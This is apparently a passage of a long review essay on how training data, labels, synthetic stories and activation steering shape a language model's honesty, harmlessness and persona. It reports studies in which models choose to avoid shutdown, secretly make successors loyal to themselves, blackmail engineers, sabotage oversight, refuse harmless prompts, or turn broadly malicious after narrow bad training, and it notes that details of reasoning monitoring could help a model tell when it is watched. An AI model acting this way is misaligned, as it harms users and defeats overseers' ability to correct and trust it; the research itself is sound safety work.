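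Nobody knows how thorough a deception filter would have to be, and experiments on later training give only a hint. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed examples of bad conduct into the data used to train finished models further. A 1% share lowered the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B by 25%. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size, showed no clear rise in deception until the share reached about 30%, and even then its deception rate rose only from 25.7% to 30.6%. If pretraining behaved like this, a filter that left 1% of the documents deceitful might achieve almost nothing for one model and a lot for another. The comparison is rough, since examples at the end of training probably affect a model more than the same examples scattered through trillions of tokens.

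*AVCORP* takes the opposite approach and tries to teach a model to recognise deception without teaching it to deceive. It contains 5,000 utterances from a game in which some players secretly belong to the Evil side, with labels for the deceptive tactics they use. None of the accompanying reasoning takes an Evil player's point of view or plans a lie, so a model trained on it practises thinking like the fraud investigator. The paper concedes that the labelled lines still show deceptive moves that a model could learn to imitate. A language model wrote all the dialogue, which may lack the hesitations and emotional cues of real liars. The paper does not test whether the skill carries over outside the game.

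Researchers could test premise 3 directly by training three models on corpora of the same size. The first corpus would be complete. The second would leave out deceitful text, such as scam letters and fake reviews, but keep text that describes deceit, such as court reports and consumer advice. The third would leave out both. The researchers would then ask each model to pick out real scam letters from a mix of scam letters and honest but odd ones, like the widow's. If the second model did as well as the first, developers could remove the scam letters and keep the court reports. If it did as badly as the third, descriptions would be a poor substitute for examples. The researchers would also have to ask all three models to write a scam letter, because the second model might write one as well as the first.

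## Rewriting, labelling and adding text instead of removing it

Instead of deleting a scam letter from the corpus, a developer can have a language model rewrite it as a warning about scams, label it as fraud, or leave it unchanged and add text in which an assistant deals with such letters properly. Each method lets the model learn about fraud. The aim is to lower the fraudster's weight in the sum over characters when the assistant is writing, while keeping the model's knowledge of how fraudsters write.

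### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini and colleagues tried several of these methods on a collection of educational web pages. Two classifiers scored each page for harm from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The researchers used the higher score because they would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one.

A language model then rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. One page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and a box for comments. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how racism led to it. Other rewrites were podcasts or classroom lectures. In total, the rewrites came to about 100 billion tokens.

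For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers produced dialogues instead. One speaker asks for something harmful, such as help with a fraud, and the other politely refuses, says why, and sometimes suggests an alternative. The speakers have various names and jobs, so the one who refuses may be a teacher or a student as well as an assistant. A language model then turned these dialogues into articles about why the conduct is wrong. The researchers call these articles moral education.

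They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of this text. Each model received the same kind of safety training, then a little training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows the attack success rate after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
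| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |

Every addition made the model safer. Maini and colleagues describe moral education as the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 percentage points and the refusals lowered it by 8.5. It is not very surprising that a model refuses more often after reading many refusals. The rewritten pages are more interesting evidence, because they explain harm and mostly don't show anyone turning down a request.

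### What the safest text lacked

The model trained on only the safest pages was the worst of the five. Maini and colleagues attribute this to its lack of exposure to unsafe patterns, an idea that predates their experiment. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) makes a similar claim about filtering, citing Xu and colleagues (2020).

The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, however. Pages that score 0 differ from the rest of the web in many ways besides being harmless. They probably contain less history, news and medicine, and Maini and colleagues warn that training only on a safe subset risks losing much factual knowledge. Their safest-text model may have complied with harmful requests because it lacked the knowledge to recognise the harm in them, or because it was a weaker model whose safety training wore off sooner. A fairer comparison would remove an equal quantity of harmless text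 on the same subjects from another model's corpus. If that model also got worse, the lack of vice in the training text would not be the explanation.

### Labels and warning tags

Labelling has a longer history than rewriting. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used *conditional training*, in which they scored text by how well it matched human preferences and trained models on the text together with markers for the scores. To use such a model, the developer begins the prompt with the marker for good text. Maini and colleagues report that models of around 100 million parameters trained this way wrote less toxic text than models that had learned the preferences only in fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining.

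The fraud example shows what such a label can do. Suppose fraudsters wrote 2% of the corpus, and a classifier marks 95% of their documents "bad" and everything else "good". If the model always starts from the "good" marker, the odds that it is continuing a fraudster's text are

$$\frac{P(\text{fraudster}\mid \text{good}, x)}{P(\text{others}\mid \text{good}, x)} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.05}{0.98}\; r(x)$$

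where $r(x)$ is again the number of times likelier the text $x$ is to come from a fraudster than from anyone else. With no suspicious lines, the chance is about 0.1%, and with one line it is about 3%. Those are the figures for the filtered corpus. The labelled model, though, has trained on all 20,000 fraudulent documents and not just the 1,000 that the classifier missed, so it should be much better at recognising a scam.

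The label has the same weakness as the filter, because two or three more suspicious lines would still bring the fraudster back. It also adds a new weakness, since anyone who can put the "bad" marker in front of a prompt gets a fraudster immediately.

Maini and colleagues used a different kind of label, a special warning tag inserted at random positions in harmful text and never in harmless text. The tags made up 5% of the harmful text's length. The model learned to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag is a running estimate of whether the text is harmful.

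They used this estimate to guide the model's writing. Their software keeps several candidate continuations at once. At each step it discards the half most likely to be followed by a warning tag, then keeps the most likely continuations from the rest. This combines in one model the classifier and fluent writer from the discussion of Plato, where keeping the lines that looked most like fraud produced a writer of frauds. Discarding the most harmful candidates instead produces a safer assistant, but someone with a copy of the model could reverse the rule and keep the worst half.

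With the tags, the attack success rate after the mathematics training fell to about 8%. A model trained with the tags only in fine-tuning, after "standard pretraining", had a rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to connect the tag with the harm during pretraining. They may be right, but the comparison seems to change more than the timing of the tags. If "standard pretraining" means what it did elsewhere in their experiments, the second model was also pretrained without the rewritten pages, the refusals and the moral education, which had lowered the rate to 20.0% without any tags.

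Part of the improvement may also have come from a general reluctance to answer. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested the released model and found that it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, while their own models of the same size refused 13.6% to 17.2%. When they applied their own post-training to the pretrained version of the released model, it refused 17.3% but gave in to more attacks. Maini and colleagues had found no such loss of helpfulness on a different set of harmless requests, although their introduction mentions a modest one.

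### When a model should meet harmful text

Plato wanted a judge to form a good character before studying evil, and a developer can pretrain a model in the same order. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same data and model size as Maini's team. They compare this order to the way people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars.

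Some of their models trained only on safe pages at first, with the rewritten pages, refusals and tagged text added after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Another model trained with these additions from the beginning, and one trained only on safe pages throughout. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens.

The best time to introduce material other than safe pages depended on how the researchers generated text from the model. Under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those trained only on safe pages for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the least safe was the one trained only on safe pages throughout. After further training on mathematics, introducing the other material at about 20% gave the best results. When the researchers used the warning tags to guide generation, introducing it from the start worked best, probably because the model then had longer to learn what the tag goes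 with.

This gives Plato some support, at least for models without tag-guided writing, and it suggests that the sheltered period should be short. But the models that started earlier were also trained on more of the added text, so the amount varied along with the timing. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which makes it unlikely that the amount explains all of the difference.

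The sheltered model was pretrained on only the safest text, which contained no harmful material but also no refusals. Its poor result may therefore be due to the missing refusals rather than the missing harmful material.

Linear probes separated harmful text from harmless text most cleanly in the models trained on the added material from the start, especially when that material included tags. But these models were not the safest under ordinary sampling. Similarly, in the 4chan experiments, the model with the clearest internal concept of toxicity did not behave best by default.

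### Comments in the assistant's voice

Minder's team developed a version that keeps harmful documents in the corpus word for word and adds the assistant's comments on them. The researchers first wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted the assistant to have. A language model then read each harmful document up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection on it, averaging 53 tokens, in keeping with the constitution. A marker precedes each reflection, and the same marker introduces the assistant's replies in post-training.

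The researchers also added reflections to an equal quantity of harmless text, so that the assistant would not appear only alongside harmful text. In total, the reflections made up about 0.5% of the training tokens. If a swindler's letter is kept in full with a reflection inserted in the middle, the model has to learn both how swindlers write and what the assistant thinks of them in order to predict the whole text.

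The models had up to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One comparison model trained on the same documents without reflections. Another processed the harmful documents but was not trained to predict them, using the loss masking that Rathi and Radford applied to medicine. All the models received the same post-training. The models with reflections resisted attacks better than either comparison model. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, the larger model with reflections from the start of pretraining chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the model without any. Adding reflections only at the end of pretraining made models more resistant to attacks but did not improve their choices in the dilemmas.

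One variation bears on premise 2, the claim that recognising a vice requires a picture good enough to predict it. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, Minder and colleagues kept the reflections but stopped training the model to predict the harmful documents around them. That model did about as well on questions about the constitution as one trained without reflections. So the reflections seem to have helped only when the model also learned to predict the documents they were about.

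That weakens the case for masking the swindler's letter in a court report and training only on the judge's words. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from one small model, and even with masking the reflections slightly improved its resistance to attacks.

Third-person reflections also did little to improve results on the constitution test. A remark that the letter is dishonest teaches the model about the letter, while "I would not help with this" also teaches it about the speaker, whose character post-training can then build on.

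### Stories about bad AI

A second source of bad examples is the large amount of writing about artificial intelligence in an assistant's training corpus. In much of it, the AI lies, schemes or kills people. A base model told that it is an AI assistant will predict what an AI would do, which it has learned partly from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Tice and colleagues call the result *self-fulfilling misalignment* and credit a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

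They tested the idea with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always has some attraction, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers asked every question in eight forms, varying the wording and the order of the answers.

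They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on an ordinary corpus, and another on the same corpus without its discussion of AI. For the remaining two, the researchers generated documents based on 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 for each question and each kind of behaviour. These included news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, and made up about 1% of the training text. One model was trained on documents in which an AI does the bad thing, and the other on documents in which it does the good thing. The researchers generated no documents for the other 1,503 questions, to test whether the training also affected behaviour on questions the documents didn't cover.

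The table gives the share of bad choices. The last column covers the questions with matching documents, after post-training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Matching documents | No matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
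| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Stories about good AI had a far larger effect than stories about bad AI, and counting examples can't explain the difference. Suppose a model chose badly as often as the AIs in its corpus, and 45 of every 100 of those AIs behaved badly. A developer would have to add 400 good AIs for every 100 already there to lower the model's rate of bad choices to 9%. Adding 400 bad ones instead should raise the rate to 89%, but the measured rate rose only to 51%, and it didn't rise at all on the questions without matching documents.

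The model must have learned something more general from the good stories. The documents explain why the AI rejected the alternative, and those reasons can apply to situations that no document describes. Another, less favorable possibility is that the good options sound alike and the model learned to pick answers with a certain tone.

Timing also mattered. When the researchers added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, the base models chose badly 67% to 73% of the time. After post-training, these models still chose badly 42% to 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model and 21% for the model trained on bad stories throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that long exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to find and correct, as Li and colleagues argued about toxic text, but they don't claim to understand the result. The bad choices of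 the model with long exposure fell sharply at the start of the last stage of pretraining, even though it was still being trained on bad stories at the same rate.

The good result also looks less remarkable when compared with ordinary models of similar size. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which were trained without the added stories, made bad choices 8% and 13% of the time with the same instruction. Other training can therefore reach about 9% on this test, so the experiment shows only that the stories help when everything else stays the same.

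### Whether fiction is to blame

Anthropic has explained its own models' behaviour in a similar way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now thinks this behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

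The experiment by Tice and colleagues makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. Removing discussion of AI reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%, which leaves most of them unexplained. Some of the rest may be guesses, since a model that knew nothing would choose badly half the time. Others may be learned from text about people. Fraudulent accountants and ambitious ministers also hide things from their superiors and resist losing their jobs, and a model that has read little about AI may imitate them.

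Researchers disagree about whether good fiction repairs the damage. Tice and colleagues also rewrote old novels to include a kind AI, such as a cheerful companion for Huckleberry Finn, but this worked much less well than the documents about difficult choices. They suspect that too many of the words describe scenery and plot, or that their models were too small to apply lessons from the stories to situations such as a threat of shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's public summary, reports that stories about admirable AIs did help, along with documents about the constitution the company wrote for Claude, even though neither resembled the tests. Anthropic's models are much larger, which may account for the difference.

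The summary also says that teaching a model the principles behind good conduct can work better than showing it examples alone, and that doing both works best. In another experiment on Anthropic's alignment research blog, models likewise behaved best when they had read explanatory documents and then trained on examples. The forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* describes all this as Anthropic adopting the approach that Tice and colleagues studied.

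### Giving the vice to somebody else

All four models in the Tice experiment were trained on text that included human vice. The filter targeted only writing about AI and other non-human minds. It searched for names such as Skynet, or for a word like "robot" in the same document as a word like "kills", and it also caught a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. A novel about a human embezzler would have passed the filter unless it contained such terms.

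The good stories therefore change which character deceit belongs to, while leaving it in the model. The model can still write an embezzler for a novelist, but it gives that character less weight when the context identifies the speaker as an AI assistant. This makes the model more like the fraud investigator.

Steven Byrnes's thought experiment about honesty depends on the same connection between a description and the conduct that usually follows it. Here the description is "AI assistant", and the developer can write much of the text that gives it meaning.

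Tice and colleagues tested whether a model could also learn to associate good conduct with a name that had no history. They wrote 28,872 stories about an invented being, known only by a special token, that follows a list of good principles. When they told the model trained on these stories that it was this being, it made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model. The comparison is imperfect because the model trained on the stories had also trained on a corpus without discussion of AI, which helps by itself.

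The good AIs in the added documents often consider the bad action, see what it would gain them, and decide against it. These documents describe a vice without recommending it, as premise 3 requires. A model trained on no text about AI in difficult situations has no such example to follow. Tice and colleagues give this as one reason adding good stories worked better than filtering.

Their other reason for not recommending the filter is that it added little to the good stories. After post-training, the model with both chose badly 7% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the stories alone. They would still filter some subjects, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when somebody is watching.

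Their evidence has clear limits. Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting, and psychopaths can give respectable answers to psychologists' "Would you?" questions and still behave badly. The models were small, and the researchers trained only one of each kind. They also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now a large part of how companies train their models.

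### What further training can undo

If vice stays in the model under another character's name, later training might make the assistant show it again. Tice and colleagues tested this by training their finished models on harmful advice about health, money or dangerous sports. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general. This happened to all four models, and no pretraining mixture reliably prevented it. For example, after training on reckless financial advice, the model with good stories recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Further training on harmless material, mostly programming and multiple-choice questions, did not cause this general bad behaviour.

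In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a much milder test than deliberately bad advice, with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to voyages. Some models read documents about AI dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others read about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. Each model then trained on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter, so the examples fitted either motive.

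When the two motives conflicted, the models trained on the added charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on the added profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher put profit before the charter. After this change, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, although they had already been trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. When the same number of examples instead put the charter before profit, the profit models chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

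In conversation, the charter models hardly changed. They could still state the rules, and still claimed to prefer following rules to making money. In a version of the experiment that used reinforcement learning, some models quoted the charter while reasoning and then picked the cheap crew anyway. A handful of examples had changed the models' disposition, meaning the character they acted as, but not their knowledge of what a fair dispatcher would do.

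Documents that only described the charter's rules also taught less than documents that showed a dispatcher applying them. On two rules that never came up in the later examples, the largest model complied 53% of the time if it had read about them and 19% if it had not, and this gain shrank when the documents contained only descriptions. This is a problem for any plan to teach a model about vice through explanation alone. The same researchers cite work by Mayne and colleagues suggesting that models can fail to take in negations when they learn from documents. If so, a rewritten page that says "an honest adviser would never do this" may teach the model the behaviour more effectively than it teaches that honest advisers avoid it.

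Choosing the cheapest crew is hardly a vice, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in an invented setting. They also expect leading companies to have better methods than the published ones. But they mention an OpenAI test from March 2026 in which the effects of added documents tended to disappear when the models later learned to reason. A real post-training set with millions of conversations could easily contain a few in which the assistant is rewarded for flattery or a convenient half-truth.

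Developers can repair some of this damage as they go. After Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry course, the models complied with between 20% and 60% of one set of harmful requests, up from about 2%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 examples from the original safety training, the rate stayed at about 2%. Mixing in safety examples works for a company that does all the further training itself, but it can't protect a model that anyone can download and train on whatever they like.

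## Whether a vice the model knows can be suppressed without harm to the rest

All the methods so far work through the text a model trains on. A developer can also change a finished model's internal activations while it writes, to try to reduce abusiveness or deceit without changing anything else. If this worked perfectly, premise 4 would be false, because a model could predict a vice without anyone being able to make it act the vice out. How well it works depends on where in the activations the vice is represented and what else is represented nearby.

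### Concept directions and overlap

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token it processes. A list of 1,024 numbers marks a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. A *concept direction* for toxicity is one along which abusive text lies further than friendly text. Researchers can find one by training a linear probe to tell abusive text from friendly text and taking the direction in which the probe's toxicity score rises fastest.

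*Steering* shifts the activations along such a direction. Write $h$ for the activations, $v$ for a direction of length one, and $\alpha$ for the size of the shift:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ turns the concept down. But the shift also changes the model's reading on any other concept, with direction $w$:

$$h' \cdot w = h \cdot w + \alpha\,(v \cdot w)$$

If the directions for toxicity and the other concept are at right angles, $v \cdot w$ is zero and the other concept does not change. If $v \cdot w$ is 0.4, moving toxicity by 10 units moves the other concept by 4.

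Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest absolute overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

It runs from 0 to 1. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

or more. Li's toy network had 12 patterns to fit into 4 dimensions, which gives $\sqrt{8/44}$, or 0.43.

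This bound applies only to the pair of directions that overlaps most, so the network could in principle keep one direction at right angles to all the others and fit the remaining 11 into three dimensions, where the bound rises only to 0.52. The bound also never exceeds $1/\sqrt{M}$, however many concepts there are, and in a model with 1,024 dimensions that is about 0.03. Lack of room therefore doesn't force a large model to mix up toxicity with other concepts.

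Training may make concepts overlap anyway. In the toy network, even the patterns with plenty of examples overlapped with some other pattern by about 0.8, and the rare ones overlapped more. A plausible reason is that an overlap causes prediction errors mainly in text where one of the concepts comes up. If abuse appears in one document in 100,000, confusing it with something harmless adds almost nothing to the model's total error, far less than confusing two common concepts would. If toxicity shares its direction with more common concepts in models trained on cleaned text, as Li and colleagues suspect, steering hard against it also damages those concepts.

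The entanglement measure uses an absolute value so that exact opposites count as entangled. That makes sense for unrelated concepts but is odd for virtues and vices. If the directions for honesty and dishonesty were exact opposites, their entanglement would be 1, yet steering away from dishonesty would make the model more honest. An overlap causes harm only if the developer wants the other concept to stay as it is.

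### Steering the models trained on 4chan text

Li's team tried this on the 1-billion-parameter models they had trained on a fixed amount of clean web text plus a share of 4chan posts, from 0% to 25%. They fitted toxicity probes to the model's 384 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. As the model wrote, they shifted the output of 30 heads with accurate probes away from toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and loss is the model's prediction error on ordinary web text.

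| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity on Toxigen | Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

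Without steering, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the same model was less than half as toxic on Toxigen as a model trained without 4chan text. Its loss was nearly the same, so the steering had little effect on the rest of its language.

Strong steering nearly eliminated the toxicity, but the model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, meaning that the probability it gave the actual next token fell from about 7.3% to about 4.0% on average. Toxicity fell this far only with a considerable drop in ordinary competence, as the weak version of the inseparability argument predicts.

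The advantage of the 4chan model also depends on the test. On Toxigen, it was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering, and its loss was lower. On Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of unfinished sentences chosen to draw abuse out of GPT-2, the 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85. The clean model was less toxic at nearly the same loss, scoring 13.3 at 2.88, so training on 4chan text gave no advantage in that comparison.

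When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity under steering rose again, although it stayed below the clean model's. Li and colleagues consider 10% the best share for models and corpora this small, and advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

The extra text also helped some kinds of post-training. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on Toxigen was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. With ordinary training on good examples, the gap was less than two points. An automated attack on 200 harmful requests succeeded about 80% of the time on both models without steering. With strong steering, it still succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model.

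Their explanation is that the 4chan text gave toxicity a cleaner direction of its own. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the result, because they measured entanglement only in the toy network. In the larger models, they found that probes for toxicity were about one point more accurate on average, and that 11 of the 50 words closest to the toxicity direction were toxic, up from 6. These findings fit the explanation but don't prove it. The study also covers only toxicity, which readers can mostly recognize from the text alone. It doesn't show whether a developer could steer against deceit, which depends on what the speaker believes.

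### Whether steering also dulls recognition

Li's team, like Longpre's, measured recognition of toxicity only in models without steering. Under Premise 1, it matters whether steered models can recognise it too, because an assistant that can't recognise abuse would be bad at protecting people from it, even if it no longer writes any.

Steering may suppress a vice without erasing the information the model uses to recognize it, because it subtracts the same amount from every text's reading. If a threatening letter reads 8 on the toxicity direction and a friendly one reads 2, shifting both down by 6 leaves them at 2 and −4. The gap is still 6, so a probe with an adjusted threshold could tell them apart as well as before. But the model's later layers learned during training that 8 means abuse and 2 means a normal letter. They still use the old threshold, so they may now treat the threat as normal.

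A harsher method, ablation, deletes the concept's part of the activations altogether:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Every text then has a value of exactly 0 along that direction, so the direction no longer distinguishes the threat from the friendly letter. If the model doesn't represent the difference in any other way, it has lost its knowledge of the vice.

If a model uses one direction in its activations for both "this text is abusive" and "the next thing I write will be abusive", suppressing abusive writing also weakens the model's ability to recognize abuse. If it uses two, a developer could suppress the writing without weakening the recognition. To check, a developer could fit one probe to letters the model reads and another to letters it writes, then steer along each direction in turn and measure both abuse and recognition of abuse. A simpler precaution is to steer only while the assistant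 writes its reply, so that steering doesn't affect how the model reads the user's letter. Steering could still make it harder for the assistant to write an accurate warning about the letter, because a warning about threats contains some of the same words as a threat.

### When one vice brings the others

Suppressing abusiveness would be of limited use if it were tied to lying and cruelty. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that such vices are at least partly linked. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, further on 6,000 requests for Python code answered with code that had undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that praised the Nazis. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues also found it when they trained their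 models on harmful advice.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more bad behavior in other areas than training on absurd advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer, not written examples of bad ones. A score carries little information about how to be wicked, so the researchers suspect that the training drew on something the model already had.

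In his interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans gives an explanation that fits the sum over characters. Someone who secretly sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest is very odd, and hardly appears in human writing. Suppose generally malicious characters have 100 times the weight of characters who are malicious only about code. An example of sabotaged code multiplies both weights by about the same factor, so the ratio stays at about 100 to 1 and the assistant becomes generally malicious.

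The OpenAI team looked for this character inside the model using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a very large number of features, each with its own direction and few of them active at once. Comparing GPT-4o before and after the bad training, they narrowed 2.1 million features down to the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed the misbehaviour in the badly trained versions.

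Several of the other features concerned sarcasm and satire. One was most active on long sarcastic passages of bad advice, like a humorist's guide to ruining a marriage. Satire of this kind is hardly a vice, and suppressing these features to prevent malice would probably also weaken the assistant's sense of humour and possibly make it miss other people's jokes.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four smaller open models. Training on bad medical, legal or security advice strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and "uncensored" characters, and weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had nothing to do with good or bad conduct. Still, steering a single feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time,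 compared with at most 35% from the bad training. Steering features picked at random from those that changed most had almost no such effect.

A search of a million web pages for text that activates these features returned descriptions of villains from fan sites, stories of domination, political blogs, and first-person accounts of abuse. A filter that removed all such text would therefore delete victims' testimony along with the descriptions of villains.

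Training on the pages did not make the models coherently malicious. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent about a third of the time. When Vetter and colleagues instead trained models on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same pages, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned, and the writing was fairly coherent. They suggest that bad training attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. If so, the effect of bad lines depends on who speaks them, as it did in the stories about good and bad AI. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the models' features originally came from these pages or any like them.

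The vices are fairly loosely connected. In GPT-4o, steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly malicious. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the spread as broad but uneven. A model's activations on a question before the bad training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The bad training seems to amplify connections that pretraining had already made, some much stronger than others.

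### Training data that looks harmless

Some of these connections are hard to guess from the data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. Unlike Evans's 90 facts about Hitler, the unpopular tastes don't identify anybody. The best explanation may be that people who write such answers online are often trolling.

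Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict such effects before training. They combined 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of misconduct, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each combination, they measured whether the training significantly increased that misconduct on multiple-choice questions. Then they asked leading language models to predict the result from a description of the model and 100 of the training examples.

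The language models predicted poorly, scoring between 0.48 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A purpose-built system scored 0.80. In that system, one AI model examines the whole dataset, another rates how strongly the data encourages each kind of misconduct and how deliberate that encouragement is, and a simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often each kind tends to appear.

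The most useful predictor was the highest rating a dataset received for any kind of misconduct. This rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misconduct that appeared after training, so a dataset that strongly encourages one vice tends to produce several. However, only about 22% of the combinations in the main test showed an increase, though some of the datasets were harmless controls.

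Chen and colleagues also used the system to filter 1,000 ordinary chat examples that had already passed OpenAI's moderation. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models tested picked up less misconduct from the filtered data than from the full data. Other comparisons gave weaker evidence that the filter can catch vice that looks like virtue. Filtering had mixed results compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. In open conversation, GPT-4.1's misconduct score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on the full data, with overlapping margins of error.

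### Whether virtue is the other end of the same line

If a model's vices are linked, its virtues might be too, and the two groups might even be opposite ends of one direction. A developer could then make the model more honest, kind and fair with a single adjustment.

Evans predicts that narrow good training will spread in the same way as narrow bad training, and there is some evidence for this. Wang's team trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though health advice has nothing to do with code. Joshi and colleagues similarly found that training a model on truthful answers made it more truthful about unrelated questions.

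But the 120 examples in the GPT-4o experiment restored a character that OpenAI's post-training had already built, which is much easier than creating one. Evans also points out that almost any kind of misalignment is bad, while developers want one particular kind of good conduct. Aristotle made a related remark about people, who can go wrong in many ways and right in only one. Evans adds that developers want this conduct nearly every time, because with a billion users even a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misconduct would affect a great many people.

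*Persona vectors*, a method from 2025 that Evans worked on with researchers at Anthropic, come closest to the idea of a dial. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as "sycophantic". The researchers collect a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtract the second average from the first:

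$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

Adding the vector strengthens the trait and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also check the model's position along the vector for unwanted changes after further training.

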